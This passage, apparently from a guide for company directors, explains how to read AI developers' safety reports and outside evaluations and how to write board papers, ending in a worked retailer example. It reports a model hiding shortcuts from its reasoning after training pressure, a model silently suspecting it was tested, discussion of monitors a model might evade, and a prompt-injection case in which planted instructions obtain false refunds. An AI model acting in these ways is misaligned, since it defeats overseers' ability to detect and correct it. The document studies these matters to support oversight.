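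The two parts of the argument are also less independent than they seem, because both rely on tests of how well the model can hide what it is doing. If those tests underestimated that ability, the model could have concealed bad intentions from the assessors and could also evade the monitors, so both parts would fail together.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests and found that, in about 29% of transcripts, it suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. This makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, though the suspicion alone doesn't show that the model would otherwise have behaved worse. Redwood Research has challenged Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected a model with consistently bad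 goals, but Redwood also considers models at this level unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

The report is weakest on what would change its conclusion, which it covers in one paragraph. Anthropic explains there that small differences in training can change a model's behaviour, so it would probably repeat the analysis for a new model. It doesn't name anything that would make it restrict its current model, such as a monitor catching the model hiding an action from staff.

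Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but a director briefed on the first version could have gone on believing that the whole system had been tested. Anyone preparing a board paper from a published report should check whether the author has changed it since.

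### A release decision that no threshold required

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model is about 245 pages long. Its one-page abstract states plainly that Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

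According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a board paper that covered only the policy's thresholds would have left out the main reason for the decision.

The card's conclusions on catastrophic risk are more detailed than the single rating in the risk report:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the risk is very low but not negligible.
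- **New weapons of this kind:** the risk would be low even with a general release, but with substantial uncertainty.
- **Harmful actions by the model itself:** the risk is very low, but higher than for previous models.
- **Automated research:** the model has not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic is less confident of this than it was for any earlier model.

The second and fourth conclusions state the judgement and the confidence in it separately, which gives directors a reason to look harder at those two. Anthropic also explains that its confidence has fallen because the model scores near the maximum on many of the tests with clear-cut answers. The company therefore relies more on trends and on staff impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

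The word "catastrophic" could easily mislead a director, because the card defines it in two ways. In Anthropic's policy, it means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. For legal compliance, it also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The conclusion that catastrophic risks remain low uses the first meaning, so it doesn't rule out an accident that kills 60 people.

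Few directors will read 245 pages, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts the system card for those later models at 319. Other people publish shorter summaries. The video *How scary is Claude Mythos?* covers 303 pages of documents in 21 minutes. After critics called his explainer too alarmist, the podcast host Rob Wiblin wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. A director may well have watched a video like this before the security team's paper arrives, so the paper should correct any important errors in it.

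### Outside checks on the hacking claims

Anthropic claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in *exploiting* them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Sceptics complained that they couldn't check this. One, quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know what part humans had played in finding the flaws.

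Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed the two skills separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

The jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Directors can use a figure in months more easily than a test score because it shows roughly how much preparation time their company has lost.

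The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme to secure software offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

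A board that saw only the rise in recorded flaws would attribute it to the model, though extra spending may have caused it. The board can still make a decision without knowing the cause. If attackers can exploit known flaws sooner, a company has less time to install fixes, whether or not the new model is also better at finding flaws.

Epoch AI also cleared up a dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. People who rated them as similar had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. A board paper that compares two suppliers' models should therefore name the exact versions.

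*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts and that no other model had completed it. That proves the simulated attack is possible, but with only ten attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

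Quinn reports on the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In dgavey's Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a commenter quotes two limitations from the institute's paper on its simulated networks: nobody was defending the networks, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms. The tests therefore can't show whether a company whose staff respond to alarms at night would have stopped the same attack early.

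These reports are not fully independent of one another. Much of the jump in Epoch AI's index came from four sets of tests, including one of Anthropic's own and one of the UK institute's. A board paper that cited Epoch AI and the institute as two separate confirmations would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### A measure that improved for the wrong reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misconduct, including *shortcuts*. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes it.

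*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty partly taught the model to stop writing about its shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

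The 61% could be misleading. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before the change and both shares are of all shortcuts. About 89 would have been open and 11 hidden at first, compared with about 35 open and 20 hidden afterwards. Total shortcuts would have fallen by about 45%, but hidden ones, which are the hardest to catch, would have risen by more than three-quarters. If the shares are of all tasks instead, the total number of shortcuts could have gone up.

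Google published the example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In its August risk report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic says it made a similar mistake by exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. When a board sees a sharp fall in bad behaviour, it should ask whether training could have taught the model to hide the behaviour, and whether the behaviour also fell on a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

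Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a structure that a board appendix could copy. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks starts with the threat model, then covers Google's assessment against its thresholds, tests by outsiders and the possibility that the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly. This puts the main reason to doubt a result next to the result.

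Google's reporting had a poor reputation not long before. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the model's safety document weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the document "meager". Customers that adopted the model at launch had to decide without the document.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

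METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses a unit that takes little technical knowledge to understand. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to the models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it grow by nearly 80% between two quarterly board meetings and tenfold in a year. This growth rate may be the most useful part of the result for directors, because it shows how quickly test results go out of date.

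However, the unit is easy to misread. In a 27-hour time horizon, the hours are how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model works. If a company gave the model ten tasks of that length, similar to METR's, it should expect about five failures, so the figure doesn't mean that the company can safely hand over three days of work. The time horizon also doesn't show how the model will fail. It might report that it is stuck, or it might delete a customer database.

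Directors would often prefer to know the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, which would be much shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this accurately would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short.

METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions, and METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A retailer's directors therefore can't conclude from a 27-hour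 time horizon that an AI agent could handle three days of customer complaints.

A board paper could put it like this:

> The best public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that have clear instructions and take a skilled person 27 hours. We expect them to do worse on our customer complaints, which are less clear-cut. We have not yet measured how often they fail on that work, or how much damage a failure would do.

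### An evaluator that couldn't publish its best evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR saw internal evidence, so it had much better access than Epoch AI's review did. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

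Others left out some of this when they summarised it, and directors are likely to hear the simplified version first. Newsroom America reported that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two", which omits the range and credits AI with the whole increase. If progress doubled and AI caused, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it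 could and could not discuss.

This handles secrecy well because readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator seeing the same material might have reached a different estimate.

### What a director could decide from each report

| Report | Risk that remains | What would change the conclusion | Decision it supports |
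|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview | "Very low", without a number | A new model; no specific event for the present one | Speed up work on safeguards |
| Anthropic's system card | Low or very low for each catastrophic risk | Safeguards good enough for a wider release | Keep the model from general release |
| Epoch AI's review | Not estimated | A comparison of models' ability to find flaws on equal budgets | Install software fixes faster |
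| AI Security Institute's assessment | Not estimated | Tests on networks with active defenders | Test the company's own defences |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Main conclusions public, most of the key evidence withheld | Hard for outsiders to judge | For Anthropic's directors, read the unredacted evidence |

Only the system card gives a decision the company had already made. The risk report comes close when Anthropic writes that it will need to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations", but directors can't approve that without a cost, a deadline and a named person responsible. The outside reports leave the decision to the reader. That is reasonable, since Epoch AI doesn't know how long a particular hospital takes to install a software fix, but somebody at the hospital has to add that information before its board can use the review.

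### Risk factors for investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States, as Anthropic did in 2026, must also describe its main *risk factors* to investors in a prospectus, in plain English and under clear headings. If they take up more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. System cards would be more useful to directors if they followed a similar rule.

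Risk factors are a poor model in other ways. Like FAIR, they count harm to the public only if it could cost the company money. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely each risk is. It also has more to fear from a lawsuit over a risk it left out than from listing one that never happens, so the list tends to grow, and readers can't easily tell which risks matter most.

### How far to trust what developers publish

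In these reports, Anthropic disclosed errors in its safety work, and Google disclosed a training mistake that outsiders would probably never have discovered. These disclosures are some evidence of honesty. But readers can't know which errors a company chose to leave out, and the same company usually picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and profits from the release.

*Guardrails for growth*, which the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Two of these are the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and the lack of proof of safety before release.

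The committee values the AI Security Institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The institute's assessment of Mythos Preview therefore shows what a government tester can do when a developer cooperates, and a board shouldn't assume that every model has been through similar tests.

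The report followed a hearing on 13 October. The committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), describes evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee planned to ask the companies whether they should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety tests. Some developers accept that they shouldn't, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a US plan for compulsory third-party reviews. The committee can only recommend changes to the law, so for now UK buyers depend largely on what developers choose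 to publish.

Developers have two main reasons for withholding detail. Anthropic removed text from its risk report on Mythos Preview if it could help people misuse AI, or if it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit of publishing it would not outweigh the drawbacks. The first reason is strong, since a full account of how testers got past a safeguard could serve as instructions for attackers. The second is harder to trust, because the company judging the public benefit also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Anthropic partly addresses this by showing the redacted text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers, and asking whether the redactions are appropriate.

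Neither reason justifies keeping the evidence from the developer's own directors, who have a duty to keep it confidential. If their board paper is based on the public version of a report, they should ask what the full version contains. A buyer's directors can't demand the full version, but their company can ask an outside evaluator what it was allowed to see and whether its conclusion depends on anything the developer removed.

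Published standards may eventually make these questions easier to answer. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two that its staff helped to write. STREAM, which at the time focused on chemical and biological weapons, sets out what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Meanwhile, a company that hires its own evaluator can copy METR's arrangement and write into the contract that the evaluator may always disclose whether anyone removed evidence that mattered to the conclusion.

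## Writing the board paper, with a worked example

An outside evaluator can leave the decision to the reader, but a board paper has to present directors with a decision to make. In a page or two, it must explain the options, what each would cost and what could still go wrong. The directors will probably read it among many other papers and discuss it for a few minutes.

Advice on writing board papers comes from directors' institutes, universities, law firms and cybersecurity agencies. Most of it is based on experience rather than tests of different layouts, so a writer should treat it as sensible convention and depart from it when another approach would suit the decision better.

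### The order of the paper

A paper about an AI finding can follow this order:

1. The decision sought, in words the board could adopt as they stand.
2. The answer in two sentences: what management recommends and the main reason.
3. The scenario: who does what, who suffers and how badly.
4. The evidence, and how much confidence the writers have in it.
5. The options, each with its cost and the risk that would remain.
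6. The recommendation, with the person responsible and any conditions.
7. Dissent: who disagrees, and why.

Board papers commonly start with the decision. AICD's *An annotated sample board paper* (2020), a template from Australia's institute of company directors, opens with a draft resolution that the board should be able to approve without amendment. Western Sydney University's *Board or Committee paper checklist* adds that people should be able to understand the recommendation by itself in the future. For example, "Approve option 2" is unclear without the rest of the paper, so the recommendation should be written out as "Launch on 1 February with record lookups switched off", which also lets staff check later whether it happened.

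*Cyber-Ready Boards* (2026), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists six topics for a cybersecurity briefing in a different order, starting with the threats facing the company and ending with the decisions that need board approval. That order may work for a regular briefing, which mostly keeps directors informed. In a paper about a launch, it would leave the decision until the end of the discussion, when time is shortest.

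Directors need to know what management recommends before they can judge whether the evidence is good enough to support it, so the recommendation belongs early in the paper. However, a director who reads "launch" in the first line may treat everything after it as support for launching. Putting real alternatives and any dissent on the same page guards against this better than delaying the recommendation.

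The Good Governance Institute's *Writing board papers* recommends offering three or four ways to solve the problem. For an AI system, one should usually be to launch as planned, and another should be stricter than management would like. The board paper should state the risk that remains under each option, or the cheapest will look best. The institute also wants directors to know who else has considered the paper. After an AI test, it is most useful to tell them whether the testers have read the final version and agree that it describes their results correctly.

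The *Cyber Security Toolkit for Boards*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that people who know what is happening in day-to-day operations must have the chance to flag problems and recommend actions. That includes technical staff, who may feel that a recommendation is not theirs to make. The board can still reject their advice.

The dissent section can be two sentences long, but it has to give the reason for the disagreement. "The lead tester would wait, because nobody has tried new attacks on the fix" gives directors something to ask about, while "Some concerns remain" doesn't help them. If nobody disagreed, the paper should name the people who had the chance to disagree.

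Recommended lengths vary. IoD Ireland's *Template for board paper preparation* limits the summary to four lines and the background to about 12, which should be enough for a director with no operational knowledge. Western Sydney University allows two pages, and the Good Governance Institute recommends 2,000 words. A paper on one finding that leads to one decision should fit on a page. A paper on releasing a frontier model with several kinds of catastrophic risk will need more, perhaps one page on the decision followed by a page on each risk.

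### What belongs in an appendix

A fact belongs in the main paper if it could change a director's vote. For example, if testers never attacked the version the company plans to launch, directors need to read that beside the result. The exact version number can go in an appendix.

The appendix is the place for:

- the test set-up, including the attackers' skill, time and instructions, and the safeguards that were on;
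- the number of attempts and successes for each attack, and the checks on whoever judged them;
- the severity rating, with its scale and the choices behind it;
- the threat model, with each step marked as tested, inferred or judged;
- the loss calculation, so that someone else can repeat it with different inputs;
- earlier board decisions about the same system.

Working attack instructions should stay out of both. Board packs go to many people, and a director can decide whether to launch without knowing the exact words that fooled the agent. The testers can keep the transcripts somewhere secure and tell directors how to see them.

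An appendix can also become a place to put bad news. One check is to give a colleague the main paper alone, ask for a decision, and then hand over the appendix. If the colleague's decision changes, the appendix contains something that belongs in the main paper.

### The *Columbia* slide

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate whether the foam could have broken through the heat-protection tiles, and presented their analysis to NASA officials on slides.

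One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy official could easily have concluded that the real damage was probably less than predicted. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis the accident investigators used, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not the predicted damage.

The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide, which gave the volume of the foam that hit the shuttle as 1,920 cubic inches. The engineers were relying on a model based on tests with 3-cubic-inch pieces, which were 640 times smaller. Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400, which was still far outside the range of the tests.

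The layout made this hard to see. The slide split 11 simple sentences across six levels of headings and bullets, and put the size comparison at one of the lowest. It used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that, in Tufte's reading, ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. Tufte suggested a more honest title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

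If the engineers had written the slide like a board paper, it might have begun:

> We can't tell whether the foam broke through the tiles. It was 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests behind our model. We need pictures of the wing to find out.

A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. Managers had already turned down the engineers' request for pictures, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The investigators also blamed pressure to keep to the flight schedule and a meeting in which people rushed to conclude that there was no safety problem. Even so, the slide made it easier for officials to believe what they expected to hear.

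Time pressure removed more of the detail. The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes, even after heavy cuts. When the mission's managers met, the subject got three minutes. A writer who expects this should decide which sentence must survive the cuts and put it first.

A warning raised at one meeting can also be left out of the next. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank two flights earlier, but nobody discussed it at the review before *Columbia*'s last launch. A board paper on an AI system should therefore mention any earlier finding that the company accepted without fixing, especially if the next version will have access to more data or money.

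A board paper on AI repeats the fault of the *Columbia* slide if its heading is "Testing confirms resilience to attack" and its last bullet reveals that the agent had no access to the payment system during the test. The heading should be the conclusion the evidence supports, such as "We have not yet tested whether attackers can take money".

### Reporting formats from cybersecurity

Companies that already report to their boards on cybersecurity can adapt the formats they use. Touhill (2026), in *Example Cybersecurity Board Reporting*, a tool in NACD's handbook, describes three:

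| Format | When directors get it | What it could cover for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page memo with a dashboard | Every board meeting | Changes in the main risks, overdue fixes and decisions that are coming up |
| Thirty-minute session | Every quarter | One scenario in depth, or whether the board's risk limits still make sense |
| One-page incident sheet, followed by a call | Within 24 hours of the company deciding that an incident is material | What the system did, whom it harmed, whether it is off and who else must be told |

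Touhill's outline for the two-page memo includes a heat map of the top five risks, a table of metrics, recent incidents, legal compliance, audit results, plans, budget requests, comparisons with other companies and new threats. A request to restrict an AI agent could easily become one line among 30. The memo should mention the request, but the decision needs its own paper.

The incident sheet is a weaker fit for AI incidents because it depends on whether an incident is "material". Under US securities rules, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it matters to investors. An agent that reveals the medical histories of 40 people may do serious harm without affecting a large company's share price, so the board might never get the sheet. Even when the incident is material, the 24 hours start only when the company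 decides that it is, which may be long after the harm began. For AI incidents, it would be better to start the 24 hours when staff confirm that a certain kind of harm has happened.

In NACD's 2025 surveys, 43% of public company directors and 56% of private company directors considered it very or extremely important to improve the quality of management's reporting on cyber risk. The samples were small (158 and 85 respondents), and the question was about cybersecurity in general. But the handbook's criticism that many updates are too technical and have little connection to the business probably applies at least as well to AI testing, which has newer jargon and fewer established measures.

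NACD also recommends that directors spend time on a few scenarios that could seriously affect the company. For each, they can ask about the possible loss, the state of the safeguards, the gaps and the dates for closing them, and any dependence on outside suppliers. These questions suit AI well because a retailer, for example, can fix its own refund rules in a week but may have to wait months for a supplier to change the model.

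British advice focuses more on the presenter. NCSC's *Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk* warns security staff to expect a 15-minute slot. They should answer the board's most important questions first, perhaps with a one-page dashboard, and open with a summary of the whole argument instead of an introduction. They should also use the same structure at every meeting, so that directors who think about the subject four times a year don't have to learn a new one each time.

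The NCSC's example of plain language is to talk about protecting computers from viruses instead of naming the antivirus product. An AI team could replace "indirect prompt injection against the tool-calling layer" with "a stranger can hide instructions in an email, and our agent will sometimes follow them". The plain version is longer, but directors can learn from it who the attacker is and what goes wrong.

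The NCSC tells experts to advise the board, not educate it. Directors approve accounts without knowing every tax rule, and they can decide what a language model may do with customers' money without knowing how it works. But the paper does have to explain a few facts about AI briefly. One is that the same message can fail 99 times and work on the next attempt, since a director used to ordinary software may assume that an attack either always works or never does.

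The NCSC encourages speakers to be upbeat and positive about their work and the challenges ahead. In the same guidance, it says that boards expect honest, matter-of-fact assessments, and warns against glossing over a risk or overstating what has been done about it. When the two conflict, a written paper should be honest and matter-of-fact, because directors reading it can't hear doubt in the writer's voice.

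### Which metrics to borrow

According to the Belgian Cyber Security Coalition, the purpose of metrics is to give the board reasonable assurance that risk is within its appetite. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) says boards should require formal reports at least every quarter, choose suitable metrics and agree a tolerance for each, based on their risk appetite. A metric probably doesn't belong on the dashboard if nobody can suggest a tolerance for it, or say what the company would do if the metric passed that tolerance.

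Some of Touhill's cybersecurity metrics transfer to AI better than others:

| Cybersecurity metric, with any target | AI version | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect an incident and recover | Time to notice that an agent is misbehaving and switch it off | Well. A drill can measure it, and a shorter time limits most kinds of harm |
| Critical systems that require a second proof of identity at login (over 98%) | High-risk actions that need a person's approval | Well, if staff actually check what they approve |
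| Sensitive data on an inventory (over 95%) | AI systems on an inventory, with the data and tools each can reach | Fairly well, but the company can't count systems it doesn't know about |
| Critical flaws more than 30 days old (under 5%) | Overdue fixes, in order of possible harm | Partly. A count by severity label would miss a harmful flaw rated Medium |
| Suppliers with a current SOC 2 report, an audit of their controls (over 90%) | AI suppliers that must give notice before they change a model | Partly. An audit of a supplier's controls doesn't show how its model behaves |
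| Staff who click on test phishing emails (under 2%) | Attack success rate | Poorly, unless the attacks and scoring stay the same |

Both figures in the phishing row are the share of tricks that worked, which makes the row look like the easiest to copy. A company can lower either figure by using weaker tricks, so the dashboard should track one fixed set of attacks and report the results of new ones separately.

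Several figures that AI teams like to report don't help a board make any decision. The most common is the number of tests run. If a dashboard shows 1,100 tests this quarter and 900 last quarter, directors can't act on the difference. Hours of red-teaming and the number of attacks blocked have the same problem. A rise in blocked attacks could mean that the filter improved, that more criminals are attacking, or that the filter now blocks ordinary customers.

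The number of findings can mislead, because it tends to rise when a company hires better testers and fall when the company stops looking. A board that set a target of fewer findings would encourage staff to search less. NACD's handbook lists the percentage of employees who complete security training as a common indicator, but attendance at an AI course shows little about whether staff would notice a fraudulent refund.

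The number of tests belongs beside a result, and gaps in testing are also worth reporting. If directors read that "two of our nine agents have gained access to payments since their last test," they can choose between paying for tests and removing the access.

### The example: two findings with misleading labels

This example uses a new retailer, and all the figures are invented. The retailer plans to launch an AI customer service agent on 1 February. The agent will answer questions, look up customers' records and issue refunds without staff approval. The board has set two limits: no more than $100,000 a year in refund fraud, and no disclosure of one customer's record to another.

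Testers reported two findings:

- **Finding A, rated Critical.** Instructions planted in a message obtained a refund that nobody was owed in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3%. The 95% interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%. The fraud team expects 2,000 to 20,000 hostile attempts a year, and each success would cost $150. At the 3% rate, the yearly loss would be $9,000 to $90,000.
- **Finding B, rated Medium.** The agent revealed another customer's record in 2 of 400 attempts. The security team assumes a 5% chance each year of a breach that costs $4m, which gives an expected loss of $200,000 a year.

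The Medium finding therefore has more than twice the expected loss of the Critical one, even at the top of the range for refund fraud. Company policy puts critical findings first, so the engineers have fixed the refund flaw but not the one that reveals customers' records. When the testers repeated their attacks on the refund flaw, none of 300 attempts worked.

### A poor summary

The board might receive this:

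> The team has completed red-teaming of the service agent, running 1,100 tests with a 98.7% pass rate. We have remediated the one Critical finding (indirect prompt injection leading to unauthorised tool use), and retesting gave a 0% attack success rate. One Medium finding (cross-session data exposure) remains open, and we are tracking it in line with policy. Residual risk is low, although some uncertainty remains. We ask the committee to note this report.

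The figures are correct. Testers made 400 attempts at each flaw and 300 more after the refund fix, and 14 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. But the pass rate combines two kinds of harm, and the 300 attempts after the fix make the record flaw look rarer. Another 3,000 failed attempts on the repaired refund system would have raised the pass rate to 99.7% without making customers' records any safer.

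The summary gives most space to the problem the engineers have dealt with. "Cross-session data exposure" obscures that the agent shows one customer's details to another, which the board has said it will not accept. The summary also omits the launch date. Directors who "note" the summary will have let the agent launch with the flaw, probably without realising they had a choice.

### The finished paper

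> We ask you to approve the launch of the service agent on 1 February, with customer-record lookups switched off until testers confirm that a fix works. The agent is ready to issue refunds, but it sometimes reveals one customer's record to another. Testers obtained another customer's record in 2 of 400 attempts. A criminal who found a way to do this in bulk could expose the names, addresses and purchases of 50,000 customers and cost us $4m. We put the chance of a bulk leak at 5% a year, but with low confidence, because this is our security team's judgement. Planted instructions also obtained false refunds in 12 of 400 attempts. After a fix, the same attacks failed all 300 times, but a 1% success rate remains possible. At that rate, 100 tries would have a 63% chance of obtaining at least one refund, and fraud could cost us $30,000 a year. We need three months, until 1 May, to fix the lookups.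 Launching with lookups on would add no cost in that time, but would carry a 1.3% chance of a bulk leak, possible smaller leaks and up to $7,500 in refund fraud. Launching with lookups off would cost $30,000 for staff to handle them, plus up to $7,500 in refund fraud. Delaying the launch would lose $120,000 in savings but carry no risk from the agent. We recommend launching with lookups off, and would do so even if a bulk leak were much less likely, because your limits allow no disclosure of customers' records. The head of customer service is responsible, and testers will check before launch that the agent can't reach the records. The lead tester would delay, because nobody has tried new attacks on the refund fix. We would launch, because the likely losses are small and we can switch refunds off within an hour.

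The paper leaves out both severity labels. If directors have already seen "Critical" and "Medium" in another report, the writer should add a sentence explaining why the order has changed. Otherwise, someone will take up discussion time asking why management is more worried about the finding rated "Medium".

The engineers have fixed the refund flaw, but the board paper still gives it a paragraph because 300 failed attempts don't rule out a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, 20,000 hostile attempts a year would produce 200 false refunds, costing $30,000. That is well within the board's limit for fraud, so the lead tester's objection is correct but doesn't have to stop the launch. The same objection about the record flaw would carry more weight, because money could not repair the harm.

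The last check before launch also matters because nobody has tested the agent with lookups off, and switching them off in the settings may not remove every route to the records. If the testers could still get a record, the recommended option would break the board's limit.

After the launch, the regular dashboard would need only a few numbers for this agent:

| Metric | Tolerance | If the agent exceeds it |
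|---|---|---|
| Customers whose records it has revealed to someone else | 0 | Switch the agent off |
| Fraudulent refunds in a month | $5,000 | Send all refunds to staff |
| Time to switch refunds off in a drill | One hour | Lower the refund limit until a drill succeeds |

### Which inputs are assumptions

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the refund attack before the fix | 3% (1.7% to 5.2%) | Tested |
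| Success rate after the fix | 0% (up to 1%) | Tested, with the old attacks only |
| Hostile attempts in a year | 2,000 to 20,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of each false refund | $150 | Assumed |
| Rate at which the agent revealed a record | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) | Tested |
| Chance of a bulk leak in a year | 5% | Assumed |
| Cost of a bulk leak | $4m | Assumed |

Unlike the refund fraud calculation, which uses a test result, the $200,000 figure for the bulk leak is one assumption multiplied by another. The testers showed that the agent can reveal a record, but not that anyone could collect 50,000. If each success revealed one record, a criminal would need about 200 attempts per record, or ten million attempts for 50,000 customers. The 5% therefore depends on someone finding a much faster method.

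The assumed chance of a bulk leak decides which flaw has the larger expected loss:

| Chance of a $4m leak in a year | Expected loss | Compared with refund fraud before the fix ($9,000 to $90,000) | Compared with refund fraud after the fix (up to $30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | Leak is larger | Leak is larger |
| 2% | $80,000 | Depends on the number of attempts | Leak is larger |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | Depends on the number of attempts | Depends on the attempts and the true success rate |
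| 0.1% | $4,000 | Fraud is larger | Depends on the attempts and the true success rate |

Before the fix, refund fraud could rank first if the yearly chance of a leak were below 2.25%, or if a leak cost less than $1.8m. It could also rank first if fraudsters made more than about 44,000 attempts a year, or if they made 20,000 and the average false refund were more than $333. Also allowing for sampling error in the 3% would widen the range for fraud to about $5,000 to $156,000, and the leak would then rank first across that whole range only if its yearly chance were above 3.9%.

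The case for switching off lookups also looks different if the board considers only money. A 5% yearly chance of a $4m leak has an expected cost of about $50,000 over three months, so paying staff $30,000 to avoid it seems worthwhile. If the yearly chance were below 3%, the staff would cost more than the expected loss they prevent. The recommendation would still stand, because the board has ruled out disclosing even one record. Even without a bulk leak, the tested rate would mean 10 to 100 disclosures a year if fraudsters tried for records as often as the retailer expects them to try for refunds.

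A director who wanted better evidence should ask for a test of whether one attacker can collect many records in a day with the retailer's account limits in place. If nobody could get more than a handful, the 5% would be hard to defend. If someone got thousands, the record flaw would rank first on any reasonable assumptions about refunds. Another 1,000 attempts at the refund attack would not settle either point.

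## Getting findings to the board and following up the decision

In a large company, several people summarise a test result before directors see it, and some of those people may want the launch to go ahead. Directors who do hear of a problem may still never learn whether anyone met the conditions they set when they voted.

### How a finding weakens on its way up

Suppose four people at the retailer write, one after another, about the flaw that reveals customers' records:

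| Writer | What they write |
|---|---|
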